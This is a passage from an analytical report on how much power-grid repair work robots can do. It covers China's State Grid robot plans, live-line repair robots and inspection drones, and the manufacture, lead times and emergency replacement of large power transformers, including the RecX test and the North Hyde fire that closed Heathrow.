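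Storm Éowyn, which hit Ireland on January 24, 2025, followed this pattern. It cut power to 768,000 customers, a large share of the country. More than half had power again within three days, but some waited over two weeks, even with help from foreign crews. Replacing a destroyed large transformer can take much longer than restoring any of these lines.

### Training and danger

The United States has roughly 125,000 electrical line workers. Fewer than 40% of them responded to Helene, because the 50,000 responders also included tree crews, damage surveyors and support staff. A storm of that size needs far more people than the local utilities employ.

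An American line worker's apprenticeship usually takes three to four years. Apprentices learn to climb, handle live wires, rig heavy loads and judge whether a damaged structure will hold. A utility can't train more line workers once a storm is on its way, so it borrows crews from places outside the storm's path.

Line work is dangerous. In recent years, around 20 in every 100,000 American line workers have died on the job each year, compared with about 3.5 for all workers. Over a 30-year career, that is about a 0.6% risk of death. Electric shocks and falls are two of the main hazards, and a robot at the top of the pole could reduce both.

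### State Grid's plan for 8,500 robots

The figure of 8,500 robots comes from Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, an exclusive report for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. State Grid planned to spend about 6.8 billion yuan on them in 2026, which Caixin's *Business Brief (April 27)* (2026) converts to $994.7 million. About 1 billion yuan of that was for research and training. The rest gives these prices per robot:

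| Type | Number | Budget in yuan | Yuan per robot | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Inspection |
| Dual-armed | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Handling equipment, responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | Work on live lines |

Nearly 60% of the robots would therefore mainly inspect equipment. China has more than 5.86 million km of 10 kV lines, so if State Grid used all the other robots on these lines, each would have about 1,700 km to cover. The actual distance would be slightly shorter because another company runs the grid in the south.

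The plan doesn't show that robots are at work. Li cited unnamed sources, and Robot Today's *State Grid’s $938M Robot Mega-Order Signals China’s Industrial AI Shift* noted that State Grid had not published the plan or issued a formal tender. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc chi hàng tỷ USD xây dựng lực lượng robot*, the company and its suppliers had not answered the South China Morning Post's request for comment. The largest purchases were due in the third quarter, but there seems to be no public count of deliveries.

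An executive at Xianheng International, a longtime supplier to the power industry, told Jiemian that state-owned companies had begun placing orders in the first quarter. Xianheng's 2025 revenue from such products was 28.88 million yuan, about 0.4% of State Grid's planned spending. Supply would have to grow very quickly to meet the plan.

Official estimates that each robot saves 500,000–800,000 yuan also need checking. An inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year, so each robot would have to replace roughly two or three inspectors, unless much of the saving comes from preventing faults. A robot may be able to replace that many at a busy substation, but this seems harder at a small one that a person visits once a month.

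The most widely quoted figure for live-line robots is that 26 provincial and municipal power companies use them. It appears in *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026), a China Daily advertorial. Yang's *China plans to invest billions on a robot army to run* says State Grid operates in 26 provincial-level regions, so the figure may only mean that each region has at least one robot.

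*Advanced robots ease electric grid maintenance* (Yang, 2022) reports that the robots did 10,000 jobs in 18 provinces and municipalities in about two years, an average of less than one job a day in each. Use has probably grown since then. *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026) describes robots in nine power units in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang, where they also trim branches and replace surge arresters. But in its social responsibility report for 2025, State Grid still listed live-line robots among the technologies it was working to bring into large-scale use.

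### Fitting a ring to a live wire

Live-line work means working on a line without switching it off, so that customers keep their power. One common robot job is to fit a grounding ring, a metal fitting on an insulated wire where crews can later test for voltage or attach an earthing cable. ChinaNews' *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) describes this job on a 10 kV line in Gansu province, nearly 3,000 m above sea level. With some details from similar robots, it goes like this:

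1. The crew checks the robot, its insulation and its tools, and parks an insulated bucket truck near the pole.
2. An operator on the ground uses a remote control to raise the robot to the wire on the truck's boom.
3. Cameras and a laser scanner locate the wire, and the operator checks the picture.
4. The robot secures the wire and strips a short piece of its insulation. One version burns off 12 cm with lasers in about two minutes.
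5. It lines up the ring with the bare metal and tightens the bolt with a socket wrench.
6. The operator checks the result and lowers the robot.

To connect a new branch line, the robot strips the wire in the same way and then clamps the branch to it.

In Tianshui, also in Gansu, a set of rings reportedly took 25 minutes with the robot and 60 by hand. The Gannan company claims an efficiency gain of about 55%. Both figures come from promotional accounts of a first job, which omit crew size and setup time. If driving, parking and safety checks took 90 minutes either way, the robot would shorten the visit by 23%, from 150 minutes to 115. The company would still need a truck and people on the ground, so the stronger argument for the robot is that nobody has to work beside a live wire.

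Robots have also done a few less routine jobs. China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025) reports that a robot took 20 minutes to make an urgent repair to a damaged insulator at five in the morning. The rest of the line was apparently intact, which made the job much easier than rebuilding a line after a storm.

The bucket truck also limits where robots can work. State Grid engineer Zhang Liming launched his first live-line robot in 2016. The fifth generation, which he presented in 2024, can reach narrow places without a truck, but full autonomy was still a goal, according to China Daily's *Power grid engineer commits to autonomous robot* (2024).

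### How much the robots do alone

Companies often describe the same job as both remote-controlled and autonomous. *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (2026) is a State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company press release about fitting devices that keep birds off poles. It says operators "remotely controlled the entire process" and that the robot's arms completed the steps autonomously. Both can be true if the operator orders each step and the robot works out the movements. The robot would then be remotely operated rather than teleoperated, but a person would still have to watch.

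Research that State Grid helped fund describes the robots' limits more openly than the company's press releases do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sky-Worker*, call fully autonomous operation "uncontrollable" and report that pure teleoperation often fails. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) explains some of the reasons. In autonomous operation, sunlight on a shiny wire can prevent the cameras from measuring its distance, and wind can move the wire by centimeters after the robot has located it. In teleoperation, an operator who guides every movement gets tired, and a sudden jerk of the hand could cause a short circuit.

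The researchers therefore combine the operator's movements with the robot's own plan:

r = (1 − α)·r_r + α·r_h

Here r_r is the position the robot has planned, r_h is the position the operator's hand indicates, and r is where the arm goes. The operator has full control when α = 1, and the robot does when α = 0. In 45 laboratory trials, three members of the research team tried α = 0.3, 0.8 and 1. The arm took shorter paths and finished faster when control was shared. It freezes if the operator's hand moves faster than 30 cm per second.

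The researchers chose α = 0.3 for a job on a live 10 kV line. This makes the movement smoother but reduces the effect of the operator's corrections. If the wind lifts the wire 4 cm after the robot has planned its path and the operator points exactly at the wire, the arm moves only 1.2 cm toward it. To reach the wire, the operator has to point about 13 cm above its old position or mark the target again.

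Other teams are trying to reduce the operator's role by training robots on recorded work. *带电作业具身智能机器人亮相2026年世界青年科学家峰会* (Bao, 2026) describes a 150 kg robot from Westlake University and State Grid's Wenzhou branch. Grid workers teleoperated it through several hundred jobs, and the team used the recordings, more than 20 hours in total, to train a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The robot can now pick up a clamp, grasp a wire and bring two wires together. A person can take over at any time.

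*《0.4kV 配网带电作业机器人技术规范》编制说明*, a 2025 note on a draft standard from State Grid units, universities and robot makers, claims that robots completed whole jobs by themselves on some low-voltage overhead lines, but gives no success rate. It also says the standard should help the field grow beyond "laboratory prototypes" and "sporadic" projects, and lists recognizing objects in cluttered surroundings among the problems the whole industry still has.

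### Drones and crawling robots

Inspection is much more automated than repair, because a drone can photograph a line without touching it. Guangdong Power Grid, in southern China, has more than 10,000 inspection drones, according to *Guangdong power company trains robots for key tasks* (Li, 2026). They make about 500,000 flights a year, or roughly one per drone per week. The company says drone inspection is 2.5 times as efficient as conventional inspection.

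A transmission line hangs from strings of porcelain discs, and a disc can look normal in photographs after it has stopped insulating. Technicians traditionally climb the tower to test each one. China Daily's *State Grid Taizhou Power Supply Company* (2025) describes a drone that places a small robot on the string. The robot then moves from disc to disc and measures the electrical resistance. In a test on a line without power, it nearly halved the time for a job that takes more than an hour by hand. Trials on live lines had only begun.

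Global Times' *China develops intelligent diagnostic robot for insulators on electricity transmission lines* describes a newer robot, completed in October 2026, that works on live 500 kV lines. It checks a string of 35 discs in six minutes with an accuracy above 95%. If that is the accuracy for each disc and errors are independent, a robot with 95% accuracy would get a whole string right only 17% of the time, while one with 99.5% accuracy would do so 84% of the time. A utility would need to know the robot's accuracy more precisely before it stopped sending climbers to check the results.

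Other machines crawl along the wire. A snake-shaped robot that inspects 10 kV lines in Kunming can pass obstacles without help, according to Xinhua's *Meet snake-shaped robot patrolling China's power lines* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026) says it can work around the clock and is meant to overcome the limits of manual and drone inspections. Neither article reports how many faults the robot has found. State Grid has also used a drone to place a robot on an ice-covered transmission line in Sichuan, where the robot removed the ice.

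Drones also help build lines. A drone can carry a light rope across a river or valley, and the crew uses that rope to pull over a stronger one and then the heavy wire. In Hubei, a State Grid company has developed a robot that installs spacers, the parts that keep paired wires apart, according to ChinaNews' *Domestically Produced Robot Achieves Unmanned High-Altitude Power Operations* (2025). These machines reduce climbing, but people still set up the winches and prepare the towers.

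### Why storm damage is harder for robots

Storm repairs are harder for robots than planned jobs. For a planned job, State Grid can choose a pole that a truck can reach, check the wires beforehand and fit the right tool. After a storm, the road may be blocked, the pole may be leaning on a house and the wire may be under a tree. Robots already have trouble locating an intact wire in bright sun or wind. When wires are tangled, someone also has to judge which piece will move when a worker cuts another.

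The repairs also vary more. Connecting branch lines makes up only about 20% of live-line work on local networks, so a robot that did only this would leave about 80% to people. The Wenzhou project's backers expect robots eventually to cover more than 60 kinds of maintenance. Even those may not include many of the combinations of damage a storm produces, and each may occur too rarely for a robot to learn it from recordings.

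Live-line robots are also less useful when the power is already off. Their main advantage is keeping people away from live wires without interrupting the supply. Once a storm has cut off a line, a crew can earth it and work by hand without causing another outage. The remaining dangers come more from falling trees, damaged poles and long shifts, and a robot on a bucket truck reduces only some of them.

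Robots could still shorten some of the work. Drones can survey damage while roads are closed, which would let crews collect the right parts before they set out. A utility could also move robots from planned maintenance to repairs where the poles are still standing, as in Zhenjiang. It would have to transport the robots' trucks and operators too, as utilities sent crews from across the country after Helene.

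## Replacing large power transformers

Utilities keep poles and wire in stock for storm repairs, but they may wait years for a new large power transformer. These machines link parts of the high-voltage grid or connect power plants to it. Most are rated at 100 MVA or more, enough to supply roughly 100 MW of demand. They make up less than 3% of the transformers on the American grid but carry 60–70% of its electricity, according to Stiegemeier (2016, *Prototype Recovery Transformer and Ballistic Protection Solutions Offer Practical Solutions*). Most of the human work on them is in making and installing them.

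### Design and core

A transformer has two or more copper coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core, which produces a voltage in the others. The ratio of the voltages in two coils equals the ratio of their turns, so a unit that lowers 345 kV to 138 kV needs 2.5 turns on the high-voltage side for every turn on the low-voltage side.

The buyer also specifies the power, the energy losses, the noise and the largest size that will fit under the bridges on the route. The specified impedance limits the current in a short circuit and determines how the transformer shares load with its neighbors. Software calculates the heat, forces and electrical stress inside the unit, but engineers choose between designs and agree on the drawings with the buyer. Many American utilities have their own specifications. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024),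 a draft report by NIAC, an advisory council to the US president, concludes that this variety makes mass production impractical and hinders automation.

The core consists of thin sheets of electrical steel, which magnetizes easily in one direction. A core of 50 to 350 tons has several thousand layers, each about 0.25 mm thick, according to Engineering Update's *At the core of transformer production*. Machines have long cut the sheets, but skilled workers continued to stack them by hand for longer, especially in large units, because stacking takes many small, precise movements. Gaps between sheets increase losses and noise. Transformers Magazine's *Automatic core manufacturing* describes a robot that stacks the sheets. The German equipment maker GEORG now claims that its robots can stack cores for units of over 100 MVA, according to Transformers Magazine's *Transformer core stacking automation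 for smart manufacturing in the digitalisation era*. It's unclear how many factories use them at that size. Workers usually still close the top of a large core by hand, since the coils have to go on first.

### Winding, drying and testing

Workers still wind large coils mostly by hand. A machine turns the coil and keeps the copper under tension, while workers guide the paper-covered conductor, insert spacers that leave channels for oil, and braze the joints. They also swap the positions of parallel strands at set points so that each carries equal current. The conductor is stiff and its paper tears easily, and a small tear can cause a short circuit years later. The next coil may have a different conductor and spacing, so a robot would repeat each program too few times to justify writing it.

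A transformer's paper insulation absorbs water from the air, and it fails at high voltage if it is damp. If a transformer contains 10 tonnes of insulation with 7% water, an oven has to remove about 650 kg of water to reach 0.5%. Automatic controllers run the heaters and vacuum pumps for days with little human help. But the insulation shrinks as it dries, so workers have to tighten the clamps around the coils before the paper absorbs moisture again. A crane then lowers the core and coils into a steel tank. Workers fit the bushings, which are the insulated terminals that carry current in and out. Pumps fill the tank with oil under vacuum.

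In the test hall, technicians connect the transformer to a generator that imitates lightning with pulses of around a million volts. Other instruments detect tiny discharges inside the insulation. The equipment produces the pulses and records the results automatically, but an engineer has to judge whether an abnormal reading comes from a flaw in the transformer, interference or a loose test lead. If the transformer fails a test, workers may have to lift out the coils and rebuild one by hand, which can take months.

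### Transport and assembly on site

Before moving a large transformer, workers drain the oil, remove the bushings and radiators, and fill the tank with dry gas. The transformer is still extremely heavy. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, brought a 174-tonne unit by boat from Rotterdam and up a river to Somerset, where specialist teams maneuvered it through Bridgwater. A 200-tonne unit in Yorkshire needed an 80 m vehicle, a police escort and rolling road closures, according to Transformers Magazine. Hydraulic equipment lifts the transformers, but people plan and steer each move because every route has different bridges, bends and parked cars.

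At the substation, a crew jacks or slides the transformer onto its foundation, refits the parts, pumps out the air and fills the tank with oil. Pumps and filters treat the oil largely by themselves. Technicians then test the transformer, its cooling and its protection relays before a control room operator connects it. Most of this work is manual because a site may install a large transformer only once in several decades. *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*, from the US Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate, puts the time for conventional transport and installation at two months or more.

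### Small transformers made in series

The cans on utility poles and the green boxes beside roads are distribution transformers, which factories build in batches. GEORG sells machines that cut and stack cores for units from 100 kVA to 10 MVA without manual work, according to Ringier Metalworking's *Cost-efficient lamination cutting and stacking* (2020). The coils are smaller and simpler than those in large power transformers, and a factory can make the same one hundreds of times.

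Even distribution transformers vary widely. One American manufacturer offers pole-mounted units in 18 sizes and 12 input voltages, which allows up to 216 combinations before other options are counted. NIAC cites an estimate of more than 80,000 different distribution transformers.

Small transformers also ran short, even though they are built in series. Their lead times peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 before easing, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026). But a manufacturer can expand output fairly easily by adding a shift or another production line. In October 2026 the American manufacturer ERMCO opened a factory extension in Quebec with three new lines for three-phase units, according to T&D World's *Powering the Grid*.

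### Lead times and prices

In the second quarter of 2025, American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports a 46-week wait for three-phase pad-mounted distribution transformers, up from 30 weeks a quarter earlier.

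Later figures vary more, partly because some are averages and others are the longest waits. The table uses figures from Fayyaz, an analyst at the research firm PTR, and PwC's estimate from ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. It also uses the consultancy Rystad's figures from Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. The last row comes from the investment bank Jefferies' research, as summarized in Financial Express' *Jefferies names 2 transformer stocks with up to 70% upside*.

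| Source | Date | Region or supplier | Size class | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz | March 2026 | Europe | Large power transformers | 4–5 years |
| Fayyaz | March 2026 | Asia-Pacific | Large power transformers | About 1 year |
| ESS News | May 2026 | United States | High-capacity units | Up to 4 years |
| Power Peak Digest | 2026 | Europe and North America | 100 MVA and above | Over 2 years, in some cases 3–6 |
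| Financial Express | October 2026 | Siemens Energy | Not specified | 4–5 years |
| Financial Express | October 2026 | Hitachi Energy | Not specified | 3–4 years |

Rystad estimates that buyers in Europe generally wait two to three years for a large transformer, while Fayyaz estimates four to five. Both could be right for different customers, since buyers with reserved factory slots probably wait less than newcomers. Jefferies's figures call for some caution because it recommends shares in companies that profit from the shortage. For a large unit ordered in Europe or the United States in 2026, a wait of two to four years seems reasonable to expect.

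In recent European contracts, transformers of 50–100 MVA cost $30,000–35,000 per MVA, or $3.0–3.5 million for a 100 MVA unit. American prices for power transformers rose 77% between 2019 and 2025. T&D World's *IEA Report* gives a similar worldwide increase of around 75% after inflation, based on a survey by the International Energy Agency.

### Why buyers wait so long

Much of the wait depends on how many orders the factory already has. A factory that completes 50 transformers a year and has 125 on order has a queue of two and a half years. If it could complete 60 a year, the queue would shrink to just over two years. Average lead times were about 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Most of today's 128 weeks is therefore probably spent waiting for a factory slot or parts, with nobody working on the transformer.

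Demand for power transformers grew much faster than factory capacity. US demand was 119% higher in 2025 than in 2019, because of new data centers, new power plants and the age of the existing units. Orders had been fairly flat for a decade before that, and some factories had closed. Manufacturers that expanded during the housing boom of 2004–2007 suffered in the financial crisis, which has made them wary of expanding again.

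A company that decides to expand still can't do it quickly. Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* that factory equipment can take two to four years to obtain. Skilled labor is another limit. American manufacturers told NIAC that a lack of workers was one of the largest obstacles to higher output, partly because some factories are in rural areas with few people to recruit. New design engineers also need time to learn to handle custom orders.

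Core steel is a weaker explanation for the current wait. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* describes a recent 60–70% fall in the steel's price while lead times for large units were still close to three years. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had quadrupled. Buyers who pay that much above cost are mostly competing for factory slots, although shortages of particular grades of steel could still delay some orders. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* also notes that the United States has only one producer of core steel, Cleveland-Cliffs, so a problem at that company could do a lot of damage.

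A single missing component can also delay a transformer whose core and coils are finished. Few suppliers make high-voltage bushings or tap changers, the switches that adjust the voltage, and Fayyaz names these two parts as the most common causes of such delays.

### Procurement or capacity?

Patrick Tarver, who owns the transformer broker Bolt Electrical, told POWER that there is no shortage. He claims he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He thinks utilities wait longer because their approved-vendor lists and layers of rules keep other suppliers out.

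Tarver earns 12–15% on each sale, so he has a financial interest in this argument. His figure also leaves out the time before the drawings are approved, but even with six months added for that, his customers would wait 18 to 20 months instead of the average 29. The Chinese manufacturer JSHP has reportedly delivered 765 kV transformers to the United States in a year. Fayyaz also estimates that factories for large units run at about 70% of capacity worldwide. Some of the idle capacity may be in plants that lack workers or parts, but some is probably in countries where Western utilities rarely buy.

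POWER points out that many utilities have legitimate reasons for their procurement rules, including testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content requirements. Early delivery would not make up for a transformer that fails after five years because of poor workmanship. Unused capacity abroad would also fill up if everyone ordered there. Procurement rules probably explain why some buyers wait four years instead of two, but they can't explain why average lead times more than doubled after 2021 unless the rules became much stricter.

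### RecX: St. Louis to Houston in under six days

In March 2012 the Recovery Transformer project, or RecX, tested how fast a crew could replace a large transformer if a suitable one already existed. The project brought together the Department of Homeland Security, the Electric Power Research Institute, the manufacturer ABB and CenterPoint Energy, a utility in Houston.

Power grids carry alternating current in three phases, and a large transformer normally handles all three in one tank. ABB instead built three 200 MVA units, one for each phase, to convert between 345 kV and 138 kV. Each weighed about 57 tonnes for transport, light enough for trucks to carry, and permits took hours instead of the weeks that heavier loads require.

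T&D World's *Ready to Roll* (2013), written by a CenterPoint manager, gives the timetable:

- Monday, 8:05 a.m.: ABB's staff in St. Louis took the partly assembled units out of storage, drained the oil and loaded them. Six trailers of parts and three oil tankers joined them for the 900-mile (1,450 km) trip.
- Tuesday: The parts arrived early, so crews could test them before the transformers came in the late afternoon. A crane set two units on an existing foundation. A specially designed trailer set down the third beside it, on its own base.
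- Wednesday to Friday: CenterPoint's 35 technicians assembled all three, working 12 to 14 hours a day. They could connect the bushings without climbing into the tanks, which kept moisture and dirt out. Treating the oil took less than a quarter of the usual time.
- Saturday: A damaged connector on a relay caused a delay of nearly four hours. The transformers began carrying load at 6:15 p.m., after 5 days, 10 hours and 10 minutes.

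RecX showed that design and preparation could shorten transport and installation from months to days, but it didn't automate the work. Thirty-five people worked 13 hours a day for three days, a total of nearly 1,400 person-hours, not counting Saturday, the drivers or ABB's staff. The transformers were still in service in late 2015, long after their one-year trial had ended.

They did not prove themselves at full load, however. Transformers in parallel share load in inverse proportion to their impedance, each measured as a percentage of its own rating. The RecX units had an impedance of 14%, twice that of the three transformers beside them. When those neighbors reached 100% of their rating, RecX would reach only

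100% × 7/14 = 50%.

In the first year or so, the transformer never carried more than half its capacity. It also had no tap changers, so CenterPoint had to lock the tap changers on neighboring units to stop current from circulating between the transformers.

The exercise assumed, above all, that a finished spare with the right voltages was waiting in storage. CenterPoint also had a sound foundation and working breakers, and its staff had set two poles and cut the conductors to length before the trucks arrived. The roads were open, and nobody had to put out a fire or remove a wrecked transformer. For a utility without a spare that waits 128 weeks for delivery and another nine for conventional installation, fast installation would save only about eight of those 137 weeks, or 6%.

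### The fire that closed Heathrow

On March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. Within a day, engineers restored power to most of the 71,655 customers affected, including part of Heathrow Airport, by routing it around the transformer rather than replacing it. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, explains how they did this.

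At 11:21 p.m., relays disconnected the burning transformer, and a standby unit took over automatically without interruption. Fire damage caused a second transformer to disconnect 28 minutes later. The standby unit was on the same circuit, so the whole substation lost its supply. By 12:47 a.m. the local distributor had restored power to about 42,000 customers. At 9:49 a.m. engineers restored part of North Hyde through lines from another substation, Iver, and all households had power by 12:24 p.m. The undamaged standby transformer returned to service early the next morning.

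Heathrow's two other supply points kept working, but the airport's network wasn't set up to switch between supply points automatically. Its engineers began reconfiguring it at 2 a.m. and finished the main substations by 6:25, then moved on to about 300 smaller ones. All terminals had power by 10:56 a.m., but passengers couldn't return until safety checks were done. NESO recommends that sites like Heathrow consider faster automatic switching, which would have helped here far more than faster transformer replacement.

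Some work had to be done on site at North Hyde. A National Grid engineer arrived by 11:50 p.m., but firefighters could not enter the substation until engineers had confirmed that the equipment was electrically safe, which they did by 6 a.m.

Rerouting also uses up the grid's spare capacity. After the standby unit returned, North Hyde depended on a single transmission circuit until two transformers at Iver came back from repair that Saturday, as scheduled. In June 2025 National Grid planned to have a new transformer in service by early 2026. That is much faster than the lead times quoted for Europe, so the company probably had a unit in stock or already on order.

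Replacing one bushing, a much smaller job than replacing the transformer, could probably have prevented the fire. In July 2018, an oil sample from the bushing showed so much moisture that National Grid's guidance called for a new one. Staff recorded the reading in the company's system, but nobody acted on it. Staff also postponed the transformer's routine maintenance several times. Software that kept urgent readings flagged until someone replaced the part might have prevented the fire.

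### Spares and shared designs

Stiegemeier, who led ABB's RecX team, writes that many utilities own some spare transformers but rarely more than one per substation. A spare often stands beside the units it would replace, where the same attack could destroy it. At North Hyde, the standby unit stood more than 30 m from the fire and survived, and National Grid plans to put the new transformer in a separate location as well.

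Utilities need far fewer spares if they can share them. Suppose there are 100 identical transformers, each with a 0.5% chance of failing beyond repair in a year, and a new one takes 2.5 years to arrive. On average,

100 × 0.005 × 2.5 = 1.25

replacements are on order at any time. If failures are independent, four shared spares leave about a 4% chance that none is available when a unit fails. If ten utilities own ten transformers each and don't share, one spare per utility leaves a 12% chance, even though they have bought ten spares between them. A storm or coordinated attack that destroyed several units at once could exhaust either stock.

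Sharing only works if the transformers are interchangeable. The RecX team estimated that its design could stand in for more than 90% of American transformers in its voltage class. A standard design for permanent use would have to meet stricter limits on losses and load sharing than an emergency unit. In Germany, the substation builder Kaufmann Electric says that one transformer design now suits about 80% of its projects, which makes planning more flexible, but it doesn't say how much time this saves. A large manufacturer told NIAC that standardization could raise output at its existing plants "by a significant factor", but gave no number.

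NIAC wants the US government to build a national reserve of transformers, but its proposal would do little during a shortage. The government would buy transformers only when factories had too few orders, and release them when lead times rose again. While factories are booked for years, the reserve would stay empty. Its main benefit would come before a shortage, because manufacturers could expand with less fear of another collapse in demand.

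### New factories and automation

Hitachi Energy plans to open the largest American factory for large power transformers in Virginia by 2028, and Siemens Energy expects to start production in North Carolina in early 2027. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) forecasts nearly 200 GVA of new capacity worldwide in 2026, an increase of about 4% on the 4,700 GVA that existed in 2025. New transformer plants also need more parts, and Hitachi Energy is building a factory in Ontario, due by 2028, to supply insulation that North America has mostly imported from Europe.

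Waits for power transformers show early signs of easing. The average American wait fell from 138 to 128 weeks between the first and second quarters of 2025, and Rystad found that lead times had largely stopped growing over the past year. It's too early to credit the new factories, since most haven't opened. Buyers have turned to suppliers in South Korea, Turkey and India, and some are refurbishing old transformers while they wait for new ones.

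There is even less evidence for automation. GEORG's robots can stack a large core, but no manufacturer seems to have published how much sooner its customers get their transformers as a result. There is no such public record for automated winding of large coils either. A robot that saved a week on the core would shorten a 128-week wait by less than 1%, unless stacking limited the whole factory's output. If robots take two to four years to arrive, as Melles says factory equipment does, one ordered at the end of 2026 would start work between late 2028 and late 2030.
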